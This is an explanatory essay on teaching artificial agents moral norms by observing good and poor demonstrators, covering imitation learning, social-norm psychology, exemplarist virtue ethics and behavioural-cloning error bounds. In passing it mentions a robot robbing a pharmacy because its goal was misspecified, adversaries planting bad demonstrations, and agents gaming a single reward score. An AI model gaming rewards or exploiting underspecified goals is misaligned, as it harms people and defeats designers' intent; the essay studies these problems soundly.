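# Learning moral norms by watching good and poor decision-makers

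## What does it mean to learn right conduct by watching?

Learning right conduct by watching means forming a view of how one should act from what other people do. Children learn a lot this way before anyone states a rule to them, and adults rely on it in an unfamiliar temple or a foreign railway station. Computer scientists train artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that choose actions, in much the same way. They call the general method imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a way of acting by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents.

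Most of the difficulty is in deciding who counts as "proficient". Some of the people a learner can watch act well and others act badly, and an onlooker often cannot tell good conduct from wrongdoing that goes unpunished. What to learn from each person is a question for moral philosophy and psychology as much as for engineering.

### A robot at the pharmacy

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Georgia Tech computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison describe a robot that has to fetch a prescription as fast as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacists or wait in line, and robbery is the fastest and cheapest option. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019), Riedl attributes the failure to the person who gave the order. People leave part of a goal unstated because other people would fill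 it in.

A milder version of the pharmacy robbery example works better here, because customers sometimes jump queues but seldom rob pharmacies. A robot arrives to collect a prescription. It can queue, which takes five minutes, or push in at the front, which takes one. Before choosing, it stands by the door and watches other customers.

Another way to get an agent to queue is to give it a rule. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, call this the top-down approach, in which experts write the rules and the agent obeys them. Its merits are that anyone can inspect a written rule and a regulator can penalise a breach. But a rule against harm needs a definition of harm for every setting, and two sensible rules can conflict. Tennant and her co-authors cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands motionless while its human colleagues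 are in danger, because moving either way would make it more likely to break one of its laws.

Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, argues that agents must learn norms partly by observation because there may be too many to program in advance, and because they differ between cultures and over time. A norm here is a standard that a community treats as binding and that classifies conduct as permitted, required or forbidden. Few everyday norms are written down. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about fifteen ordinary behaviours, such as eating, laughing and flirting, in ten situations, such as a funeral or a bus. That makes 150 norms per society, so a designer would need 13,500 entries to list them for all 90, and the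 list would still leave out other settings, such as a pharmacy.

The list would also go out of date. In the 26 societies for which Eriksson and his co-authors had figures from twenty years earlier, people had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Their respondents averaged 27 years old and more than half were students, so even this large survey gives only a partial picture of any one society.

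Learning from behaviour takes a great deal of data, and an adversary can plant bad examples among the good ones. A successful demonstration in a small simulated world also doesn't settle much. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, built a simulated town with a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy, where an agent could buy the drugs or steal them. They gave it points for each step that continued an acceptable story about fetching medicine and took a point off for anything else. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money and paid. But the researchers had written the acceptable stories by hand. The experiment supports the claim that a score built from acceptable sequences can keep an agent from stealing, but it leaves open whether a machine could find those sequences by watching a real pharmacy.

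### States, actions and scores

In machine learning, a state is a description of what matters for a choice at one moment, such as how many people are in line and where the robot stands. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If a customer queues on 95 of 100 visits when five people are waiting, the customer's policy gives queueing a probability of 0.95 in that state.

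A demonstration is a record of what someone did in a series of situations, used for learning. In its simplest form, it is a list of states, each paired with the action that followed. The demonstrator is the person or machine whose conduct the learner observes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, like most of their field, say "expert", but that term fits poorly when the demonstrator is a customer who jumps the queue.

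A reward function is a numerical score for states and actions that an agent tries to maximise, or that an observer supposes it is trying to maximise. If the robot loses one point per minute, queueing scores −5 and pushing in scores −1, so it pushes in. If its designer subtracts a further c points for pushing in, the robot queues when c is greater than 4.

Researchers usually combine these pieces in a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, and the reward function, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Fairness in a queue depends on who came first, so the designer has to include the order of arrival in the state. Harrison and Riedl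 similarly made the story so far part of each state, which made the problem larger and training slower.

### The action, the value and the rule

Suppose the robot sees twenty customers come in and all of them join the back of the line. It could learn any of three things from this.

A robot watching customers at a pharmacy could learn the action itself, such as standing behind the last person in the queue. Training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation is called behavioural cloning. The robot could instead look for the value behind the action, perhaps that these customers care about other people's time, and use it to choose its own conduct. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as one between asking "how" the demonstrator solves a task and asking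 "why". The robot could also learn an explicit rule, for example that the pharmacist serves people in order of arrival and nobody may go ahead of their turn. Recovering such rules from behaviour is called norm inference.

As long as nothing changes at the pharmacy, the action, the rule and the value all lead the robot to the back of the line. They lead to different behavior when something new happens. If the pharmacy installs a machine that hands out numbered tickets, a robot that has learned only the action stands behind the last person without a ticket and never gets served, while a robot that has learned the value or the rule takes a ticket. The value and the rule can also conflict. If the customer at the front is hunting for her purse and the pharmacist could hand over the robot's finished package without delaying anyone, concern for other people's time permits this, but the rule about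 turns forbids it.

The value is also less certain than the action. If a customer loses a point per minute as the robot does, and chooses perfectly, her queueing shows only that she would lose more than 4 points by pushing in. The penalty could be 5 points or 5,000. The difference matters when the line takes an hour, because a 5-point penalty would then be too small to make waiting the better choice.

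### What people do and what they hold one ought to do

So far the robot has treated the customers' behaviour as a guide to proper behaviour, which assumes a lot. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) uses a standard distinction in social psychology between descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The paper points out that the two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

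Their best-known experiment took place in a hospital parking garage, where 139 visitors returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. Every two hours, the researchers switched the garage floor between littered and clean. When the floor was littered, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean. An observer counting handbills would have recorded nearly four times as much littering in the dirty garage, even though the injunctive norm, Americans' disapproval of littering, was the same in both conditions.

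When a stooge dropped a handbill in plain view, littering rose from 32% to 54% in the garage that was already dirty and fell from 14% to 6% in the clean one. Cialdini and his co-authors reasoned that the lone litterer drew attention to what everyone else had done. The difference between the two garages was statistically significant, but neither the rise nor the fall was significant on its own. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again mattered, though even one piece of litter could lead people to drop more. The evidence that common practice influences people is therefore stronger than the evidence that a lone offender makes others behave better.

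However clever it is, a learner cannot work out the injunctive norm from the descriptive one. Suppose there are two towns where every customer queues. In one, people think pushing in is wrong. In the other, nobody minds pushing in, and customers queue because they like to chat while they wait. The demonstrations from the two towns are identical, pair for pair, so any method that uses only the demonstrations must return the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. More data of the same sort would not help. Behaviour can also be common without being approved of. Olson and Forbus (2022) remark in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* that cheating is quite common, yet few people would call it permissible.

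Olson and Forbus therefore have their norm-learning program store how common a behaviour is separately from its moral status. They also describe a child on a first visit to a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. The child looks round for disapproval, but nobody reacts. That is evidence that throwing shells is not forbidden, but the child still cannot tell whether it is optional or expected. To learn even this much, the child had to observe other people's reactions as well as the act.

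People often close the gap by assuming there is a norm. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* reports that three-year-olds inferred a norm from an adult's action, although the adult had given no sign of one in words or behaviour, and then enforced it when others "broke" it. The habit is presumably useful to a child surrounded by adults who mostly know what they are doing. But the inference is still a guess, and a robot with the same habit would treat the customers' chatting as a duty.

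An injunctive norm is a fact about what a community approves or condemns, and communities have approved of terrible things. A robot could therefore learn by observation exactly what a whole town condemns and still not know whether the town is right.

### Four customers who push in

Suppose the robot then sees a customer reach the front of the line ahead of five people and leave after a minute. If the customer is a poor decision-maker, there are at least four ways their decision-making could be flawed.

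The clumsy customer means to wait his turn but skips the line by accident. Juggling shopping bags, he missteps as the line shuffles forward and ends up at the counter, where the pharmacist serves him before he can correct the mistake. If such slips are rare and random, the robot can mostly ignore them, because over many visits it will usually see him wait his turn.

The ignorant customer walks up to what looks like a free counter because he has not seen the line, which bends out of sight behind a shelf. Given his belief, he did nothing wrong, so the robot should consider what he would have done had he known. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a walker heads towards a noodle shop that happens to be closed. If she thought it was open, the walk is evidence that she likes noodles. If the robot wrongly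 learns from the customer that skipping the line is acceptable, it can correct the error by learning what he could see, but not by watching him miss the line on more visits.

The weak-willed customer knows about the line, believes in queueing and planned to queue, but gives in at the counter. One common model of this, hyperbolic discounting, shrinks future gains and losses according to how far away they are. If anything d hours away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full size, the four minutes she saves might be worth 4 points immediately, while her shame takes away 6 points an hour later. At the counter the shame counts for only 3, so she pushes in. A day earlier the saving counted for 4/25, or 0.16, and the shame for 6/26, or about 0.23, so she intended to wait. A robot that assumes her choices reflect her values will conclude that she cares more about minutes than about fairness, and it will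 become more certain with every visit. Evans and his co-authors give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model might predict his behaviour well and still be wrong about what he values.

The ill-intentioned customer sees the line, knows what it is for and goes to the front because he doesn't care about other people's time. Here the robot can infer his values quite accurately from his behaviour, but it would be wrong to adopt them. His behaviour can serve as an example of what to avoid, provided that someone or something marks it as one.

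Clumsy, ignorant and weak-willed customers give imperfect demonstrations, because they aim at the right thing but fall short. An ill-intentioned customer gives an undesirable demonstration once the conduct is labelled as something to avoid. The robot can record the same thing in all four cases, that a customer went ahead of a line of five people. Copying that behavior is wrong in every case, and what the robot should do instead depends on facts about the customer that the record does not contain.

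Watching someone for longer sometimes helps an observer tell weakness of will from ignorance. In another example from Evans and colleagues, a woman walks towards a vegetarian café but turns into a donut shop on the way, even though she started nearer to an identical donut shop. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to the nearer shop. People who had earlier seen her choose the café rated temptation as the best explanation. Similarly, a customer who waits at the back of the pharmacy for two minutes and then darts forward is more plausibly weak-willed than ignorant.

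Some people who cut in line are not poor decision-makers. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked participants about 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and analysed the answers of 301 of them. The scenarios included a diabetic who urgently needed sugar and a customer who merely wanted a sandwich. Acceptance varied by degrees across the reasons, a pattern that fitted neither a flat ban on cutting in line nor an exemption for people who were not after the main service. Of everything participants rated, how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line matched their verdicts most closely.

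Unlike those participants, who read the reason in a sentence, the robot by the door has to guess it. Awad and his colleagues expect systems that learn from examples to go wrong when an exception looks very different from anything in their training. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, proposes an algorithm for extracting norms and their possible exceptions from observations.

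## Can good people serve as the standard to learn from?

The pharmacy robot would have an easier job if someone pointed to one customer and told it to learn only from her. A person who serves as a standard of good conduct is called an exemplar. Exemplars are central to virtue ethics, the family of moral theories that goes back to Aristotle and Confucius and puts character ahead of rules and results.

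### Aristotle on practice and motive

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (c. 340 BC) that people acquire virtues the way they acquire crafts. They become builders by building, and they become just by doing just acts. He holds that people are born with the capacity for virtue and develop it through habit. But people who build badly become bad builders, which is why they need a teacher.

Becoming just by doing just acts looks circular, since someone who can already do them would seem to be just already. Aristotle answers that an act is just if it is the kind of thing a just person would do, but the person doing it is just only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. A beginner can therefore start by doing just acts under guidance and develop these other qualities later. A robot that queues only because its designer deducts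 points for pushing in does the right thing without the right motive, and a camera recording its behaviour would not show that the motive was missing.

The learner still has to find out which act is just. Aristotle places each virtue between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and foolhardiness, and says the right point is where a person of practical wisdom would put it. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. He thinks the young lack it because it comes from experience. Since he gives no formula for finding the right point, a beginner first needs to find someone wise.

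### "Persons like that"

In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2010) bases a moral theory on finding good people. She starts from an account of how words like "water" get their meaning. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people could talk about water without knowing what it is made of, because they could point at some and mean "whatever is the same liquid as that". Chemists later discovered that the liquid is H₂O, but speakers had been referring to H₂O all along, even if they had false beliefs about it.

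Zagzebski treats "good person" in the same way. People point to Confucius or St Francis of Assisi and mean "persons like that", before anyone has worked out what makes them good. They pick out these exemplars through admiration, an emotion that carries an urge to imitate. She trusts admiration when it survives reflection and other people's criticism. Investigators can then use biographies, stories and psychological studies to learn what makes the exemplars good, as chemists learned what water is made of.

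The last step is to define the other moral terms by reference to exemplars. A virtue is a trait we admire in them, and a good outcome is one they aim at. The right act in a given situation is the one an exemplar would think the balance of reasons favours. A duty is an act they would feel guilty for not doing.

People can imitate an exemplar without repeating their deeds. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) writes that she admires the polar explorer Robert Falcon Scott. She has no inclination to go to the South Pole, but she wants to be the kind of person who could do such a thing.

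### When admiration picks the wrong person

According to the Gifford Archives, Zagzebski's main examples are Confucius, Leopold Socha, who hid Jews in the sewers of Lwów during the Second World War, and Jean Vanier. Vanier founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. According to L'Arche International's *Publication of the Study Commission's report*, the organisation published an independent inquiry in 2020 confirming that he had abused several women. In 2023, according to Global News, a commission of scholars identified 25 women who had experienced a sexual act or intimate gesture from him between 1952 and 2019, and the number could be higher.

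Zagzebski replies to cases like this that we can revise our list of exemplars. Someone can mistake one glass of clear liquid for water and still be right about most water. This deals with a single mistake, but it matters how people find it. An inquiry turned up facts that Vanier's admirers did not have, and people who read its findings already knew that such conduct was wrong. A defender can answer that they learned this from the other exemplars, who would all condemn what Vanier did, and that answer works as long as most of the list is sound.

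Zagzebski has given two different answers to whether a community could be wrong about most of its exemplars. In 2010 she accepted that it could be so wrong about them that even its concept of the good is mistaken. In 2013 she wrote that we could not be mistaken about most of them, and that people who routinely point to the brutal and greedy mean something else by "good". The later answer is hard to accept, because if such people only use the word differently, a child who grows up among them and learns to admire brutes has made no mistake. The earlier answer allows for error, but then admiration must be checked against something else.

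A related objection is that choosing exemplars already takes moral knowledge. To admire Socha for hiding people, and not for knowing his way around the sewers, one seemingly has to know that saving lives matters. Zagzebski would say that admiration is a feeling and does not require a list of virtues, just as thirsty people found water without chemistry. This explains how learning could begin without definitions, but it does not show that the feeling is accurate, and she agrees that other people's reactions train it.

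Her critics think her theory needs a deeper foundation than admiration. *Good, the bad and the excellent*, a thesis on her theory, argues that because cultural forces can shape admiration, it can detect goodness only if human beings have a natural orientation towards the good. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, prefers the view of Adam Smith, who judged conduct by whether an impartial onlooker could approve of it. With either addition, exemplars are good evidence about ethics rather than its foundation. That position is more defensible and still lets a learner learn a lot from exemplars, although a robot has no natural orientation towards the good unless someone builds one in.

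### Exemplars who disagree, and beginners

Exemplars also differ from one another. Zagzebski cites research by the psychologists Lawrence Walker and Karl Hennig that suggests three distinct types: just, brave and caring. She is untroubled by the idea that there may be several ways of being good. Good people might even have no single underlying nature in common, which would make "good person" a term more like "tasty drink" than like "water".

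Disagreement between exemplars is a practical problem for a robot learning at a pharmacy. Suppose a feverish man comes in behind five people. A just exemplar keeps to the order of arrival, while a caring one lets him go first. Both acts are right by Zagzebski's definition, but if each exemplar would feel guilty about doing what the other did, the robot can't conclude that it may choose freely between them. Zagzebski says that a moral theory is more like a map of the world than a manual for decisions. That is reasonable for philosophers, but the robot has to decide whether to serve the feverish man first.

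Even a single exemplar may be the wrong model for a beginner. Zagzebski imagines someone who has made conflicting promises, lied to get out of one and now has to lie again to keep the other. An exemplar would never be in this position, so there may be no fact about what she would do in it. In other cases, an exemplar's conduct might be too hard for the beginner to imitate, or might lead him into a temptation she does not feel.

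Zagzebski takes her reply from Aristotle, who advised people with a vice to aim for the opposite one, so that a coward should try to be foolhardy. Because improvement comes in stages, a beginner does better to imitate someone only somewhat better than he is, and to develop the exemplar's traits before copying her acts. Zagzebski's definition of a right act also helps, because it depends on what an exemplar would judge best in the circumstances, whether or not she has been in them. An exemplar could therefore advise the man with the two promises, but a learner who only watches her would never hear the advice.

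### Learning from bad examples

Zagzebski remarks that moral theorists almost always build on positive evaluation. But in a review of her book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, Birondo (2017) notes that her own theory gives a central role to contempt as well as admiration. If admiration identifies people to imitate, contempt should identify people to avoid resembling.

Teachers have used bad examples since antiquity. Plutarch, the Greek biographer, reports that the Spartans made their serfs drunk and showed them to young men as a warning. He thought this inhumane, but he included some badly behaved rulers in his *Lives* because he believed readers would imitate good men more eagerly if they also knew about bad ones. Stenseke (2022) similarly says in a footnote to *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* that one can learn a lot from immoral agents by learning how not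 to be like them.

Bad examples work best for a learner who also has good ones to compare them with, as Plutarch's readers did. On Aristotle's account, a virtue lies between two vices, so a bad example of one vice does not warn against the other. A soldier who learns only to be unlike the coward may become reckless. A robot in a pharmacy queue might learn only to be unlike the customer who pushes in, and so let everyone go ahead of it and never be served.

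### Machines that learn from exemplars

Engineers have taken up these ideas with more confidence than the philosophical debate supports. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) claim that imitating moral exemplars can solve the value alignment problem, the problem of matching a machine's goals to human values that nobody can fully write down. They argue that people have passed on values by imitation for centuries, and that machine learning resembles Aristotle's habituation because both improve performance through experience. Their machine would use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate an exemplar's reward function, then train its own policy on the estimate. It could also learn from exemplars what to notice. When an elderly woman boards a full bus, for example, noticing her is harder than deciding that she should have a seat.

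Suitable data for the proposal is hard to find. Berberich and Diepold suggest starting with lives of the saints, Plutarch and religious texts, and letting each culture choose its exemplars, perhaps democratically. They concede that these records are too small and describe situations too unlike ours. Their substitute is a "modern Plutarch", a crowdsourced collection of how people act in a set of test situations. The machine would then be learning from ordinary people, who might behave better than usual because they know someone is recording them. That may be a decent standard for everyday manners, but it does not solve value alignment, because the proposal still has no reliable way to decide whom to learn from.

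Berberich and Diepold also argue that a machine with the virtue of temperance would not want limitless self-improvement and so would not threaten humanity. But no human exemplar has had the chance to rewrite their own mind without limit, so the machine would have no example of someone declining to do so and would have to extend temperance to that case by itself. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a later study of language models trained on written ethical principles, states the opposite conclusion in its title.

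Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, translate Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. Their conditions build on one another:

1. **Good action.** Every state of the world has a numerical utility μ at each moment. The value ν of an action at time t is the utility of the states it begins minus the utility of the states it ends, summed from t + 1 up to a chosen horizon H. The action is good if ν is greater than 0.
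2. **Admiration.** The learner admires an action if the learner is pleased and believes that someone else did it earlier and that it was good.
3. **Exemplar.** A person becomes an exemplar for the learner once the learner has admired that person's actions at least n times.
4. **Trait.** A person has a trait if they have performed one type of action in at least m situations. The trait pairs that type of action with a general description that covers those situations.
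5. **Learning.** If the learner believes that an exemplar has a trait, the learner adopts it, and from then on performs that type of action whenever the description fits.

A virtuous person is someone whom at least n agents regard as an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous people have.

Suppose a customer lets the feverish man go ahead of her. This begins a state worth 2 points a minute, in which he has his medicine, and ends a state worth 1 point a minute, in which she is next in line. Over five minutes, ν is 10 − 5 = 5, so a robot that is pleased by the act admires it.

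Govindarajulu and his co-authors tested their system on a small simulated market. A seller had one new item and one old one, and described both truthfully when asked. A watching agent generalised from the two answers and, when asked about an old item of its own, said it was old. The program took 3.6 seconds. The test shows that a machine can learn a general disposition from two cases, whereas most machine learning needs a great many. But the researchers told the watching agent in advance that the seller was an exemplar, so the run did not test admiration.

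The trait the agent learned is also a peculiar kind of honesty. In the formula, the agent states something if it believes the statement is true and believes that making it has positive utility. A seller with this trait could keep quiet about a defect whenever it judged that the truth would do more harm than good. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, objects that the model owes more to consequentialism, the view that results make acts right or wrong, than to virtue ethics. The objection is fair, because whoever writes the utilities μ has already decided who will count as admirable. Govindarajulu and his co-authors list where those numbers come from as an open question.

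Stenseke therefore gives his own agents a goal to pursue and treats exemplars as an extra. In his 2022 simulation, 100 agents live on an island and cross bridges to look for food. They sometimes fall in the water, and they can rescue one another, share food, and tell the truth or lie about where food is. Each agent has scores for courage, generosity and honesty, each between −1 and +1, and adjusts them according to whether its actions served its goal. In some runs, an agent could also copy the scores of a randomly chosen partner if the partner had the same goal and had been more successful at it. Stenseke ran each version ten times, for 1,000 rounds each time, and measured the death rate.

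| Agents' goal | Death rate without exemplars | Death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Own interest only | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise from others | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Mix of selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Copying exemplars raised the death rate of selfish agents by about a third and lowered that of the best group by about 2%. Agents that learned nothing had a death rate of 2.45, so selfish agents would have done better not to learn. They probably did worse because they took the most successful egoist as their exemplar, and this kind of misplaced admiration is a problem for Zagzebski's theory. Copying was easier in the simulation than it would be in life, because the agents read each other's scores directly and did not have to infer character from conduct.

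The most recent of these proposals has a lower standard for its exemplars. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise two common ways of building ethics into agents that learn from rewards. They argue that fixed rules break down in ambiguous or changing conditions, and that a single reward score hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to game it. They propose treating virtues as stable habits in an agent's policy. Their roadmap has agents learn socially from imperfect exemplars, keep separate scores for separate values, stay close to a template of virtuous behaviour, and draw on a wider range of ethical traditions, such as Confucian and Persian thought.

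Earlier researchers had trained an agent to maximise its expected reward minus λL, where L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a template for virtuous behaviour, and λ sets how much the difference matters. Suppose the robot that loses 5 points by queueing and 1 by pushing in has a template that queues with probability 0.95. The robot then does best by queueing with probability 0.95 − 2/λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 4 it queues on 45% of visits, and with λ = 20 on 85%. As λ grows, the robot gets closer to being as virtuous as the template, but it never becomes more virtuous. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that a good template is hard to write for complex problems.

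They report no experiments of their own, but they suggest a useful test: changing an agent's incentives or partners to see whether its habits last. This is about as close as an outside observer can get to checking Aristotle's condition that people choose a just act for its own sake. If a robot keeps queueing after its designer removes the penalty for skipping the queue, it isn't queueing to avoid the penalty, though it could still be doing so from blind habit.

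### Is practical wisdom a generalisation from cases?

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that no such method can produce a wise machine. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn good habits, since habits follow regular patterns that a learner can pick up from examples. But full virtue also requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead. The only rule that covers this is "do what the wise person would do", which doesn't help a programmer. They think a trained system can reach the morality of a nice teenager at most, because it acts on rules or on probabilities drawn from its training cases.

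Groff and Symons's best examples involve values of different kinds. In one, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets the chance to see a favourite band in another city. A nice teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, whereas some adults would forgive the person for breaking it. One could train a machine on examples of keeping promises and on examples of seizing rare chances, but it would then need a way to decide which set applies. Groff and Symons ask whether a machine that learned this from a third set of examples would need a fourth to rank the third.

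The regress is less serious than it looks, because a wise person's decision about the geraniums already settles the conflict, and a learner can train on such decisions without a separate ranking of values. People also learn from settled conflicts, and Aristotle thought they became wise through experience of particular cases. A machine made of rule-following parts need not follow simple rules in its conduct. Stenseke points out that single neurons also follow a simple rule, yet people, whose brains are made of them, are sometimes wise.

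The deeper reason Groff and Symons give for their conclusion is that practical wisdom is by definition a power that nobody can reduce to regular sequences of situation and response. If so, a machine that agreed with wise people in every case would still lack practical wisdom. That may be right, but a patient waiting for medicine cares more about what the machine does than about whether it has practical wisdom. We need experiments to find out whether a machine's decisions would match a wise person's in new situations. Groff and Symons's main example of a trained system is too old to settle this. It is Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that could not resolve conflicts between its rules.

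They are right about the shortage of evidence, because wise exceptions are rare. Suppose an exemplar walks past five people waiting in line at the counter because a child outside has stopped breathing. Even if the robot by the door knows about the child, it will not learn from one such visit among hundreds of ordinary ones which other emergencies would justify skipping the line.

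## What does an agent gain by copying a good demonstrator?

The robot by the door can watch hundreds of ordinary visits, so copying those is more promising than copying emergencies. It can pick up conduct that nobody knows how to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. How far to stand from the next person in line is a similar case. Copying is also safer than trial and error. An agent that learns from rewards has to push in a few times before it learns that pushing in is penalized, whereas a copier can queue from the start. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add that with a copier, people need not be present at every decision. But designers do not generally intend a copier to outperform its demonstrator, and methods that try to achieve this need more than copying.

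### Copying as prediction

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the objective of behavioural cloning by asking how probable the recorded actions would be if the learner's own policy had chosen them. Treating the M recorded pairs as independent, which they are not quite, one multiplies the probabilities that the policy gives to each action. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and training looks for the parameters θ that make the sum largest:

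θ* = arg max Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ), summed over i = 1, …, M

Here π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ) is the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action aᵢ in state sᵢ. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that language models learn from text in the same way, by predicting the next word or part of a word from the text before it.

For the customer who queues on 95 of 100 visits, suppose the policy has a single parameter, the probability p of queueing. The sum is then 95 ln p + 5 ln(1 − p). It is −69.3 at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of −19.9 at p = 0.95. At p = 1, where the robot always queues, it falls to minus infinity, the worst possible score, because the policy gives zero probability to the five recorded visits on which the customer pushed in. The best copy therefore pushes in on 5% of visits, as the customer does.

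For continuous actions, such as a direction to walk in, designers often train the learner to minimise the squared distance between its action and the demonstrator's. This can average two good actions into a bad one. If half the customers pass a shop display on the left and half on the right, a learner that minimises the squared error walks into the display.

### How small errors grow

A copier can predict the demonstrator's actions well and still behave badly. Its training covers only situations the demonstrator reached, and its own actions can lead it to others. Suppose the robot stops a metre too far behind the last customer. A newcomer takes the gap for the end of the line and steps into it, leaving the robot next to the queue rather than in it. No demonstrator stood there, so the robot has no example to follow. It guesses, perhaps by moving up to the counter, and ends up even further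 from anything in its training. Covariate shift is the mismatch between the situations in training and those the robot meets, and compounding error is the build-up of mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on how much worse a learner can do than the demonstrator it copies. If the learner's average error rate is ε in situations that the demonstrator meets, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then over T steps the learner's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the excess is at most 10, which equals the maximum penalty on 10 of the 100 steps.

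In some problems, the extra mistakes do grow as fast as the bound allows, even for a learner that averages one error in a thousand steps. Over 100 steps, that average allows a 10% chance of error at the first step and no errors later. If that first error ruins all 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 10% of 100, or 10. If the same error rate is instead spread evenly over the 100 steps and the first error ruins whatever remains, the expected number is about 5.

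Ross and his co-authors' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which first trains a policy on the demonstrator's record. The learner then acts, and the demonstrator says what she would have done in each situation the learner reached. The algorithm adds her answers to the record, retrains the policy on everything collected so far and repeats the cycle. The excess cost is then at most uεT plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, and leaving out the constant, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10.

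The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. Its ε measures errors in the situations that the learner's own attempts led to, which may be harder to get right. Also, u stays small only if the demonstrator could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Someone who has drifted out of a queue can step back into it, but even a good demonstrator couldn't quickly undo a robbery. If u is as large as T, DAgger has no advantage over plain copying.

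DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. It also gives the learner an exemplar's advice about bad situations the exemplar would never have got into, which is what Zagzebski's man with the two promises needed. But the learner has to get into those situations first, either in a simulation or with real customers.

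### When plain copying is enough

Later theory is more favorable to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator at any point in a whole visit, rather than at a single step. Until the first departure, the two have been in the same situations. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether one follows the learner or the demonstrator, so the analysis adds no extra factor of T.

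Suppose a learner has |Π| candidate policies and n recorded visits, with at most R points available in each visit. With probability 1 − δ, it scores at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n points below the demonstrator. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 visits and δ = 0.05, that limit is about 8.5% of R, however many steps a visit has. If every step can add a point, R grows with the number of steps T, so the limit grows with T rather than T².

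This holds only if training uses the logarithmic objective above, the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and her policy is one of the candidates. The number of candidates also must not grow with the length of the visit, which usually means using the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, no method that asks the demonstrator again does better across all problems.

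Foster and colleagues trained agents to copy a demonstrator in making a stick figure walk and in playing the Atari game *Beamrider*. Longer runs did not noticeably widen the gap in performance between the copiers and the demonstrator. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complicated policy.

The classical bound still holds when only the learner's average error rate is known, so ten mistakes is a worst case, and a well-trained copier with enough data can do much better. The pharmacy robot may not meet the conditions for this, however, because it sees and moves differently from a person and may be unable to carry out a human policy. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that such a learner must make some mistakes and can find out which ones are serious only by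 acting in its environment. Standing slightly too far back and stepping on someone's foot may be equally large departures from a demonstration, and the recorded demonstrations do not show which matters more.

### Where copying still fails

Compounding errors return in a worse form when actions vary continuously, as walking speed does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves. A smooth, deterministic copier's errors in use can exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Changing the training algorithm does not help if the copier still learns only from the demonstrator's data.

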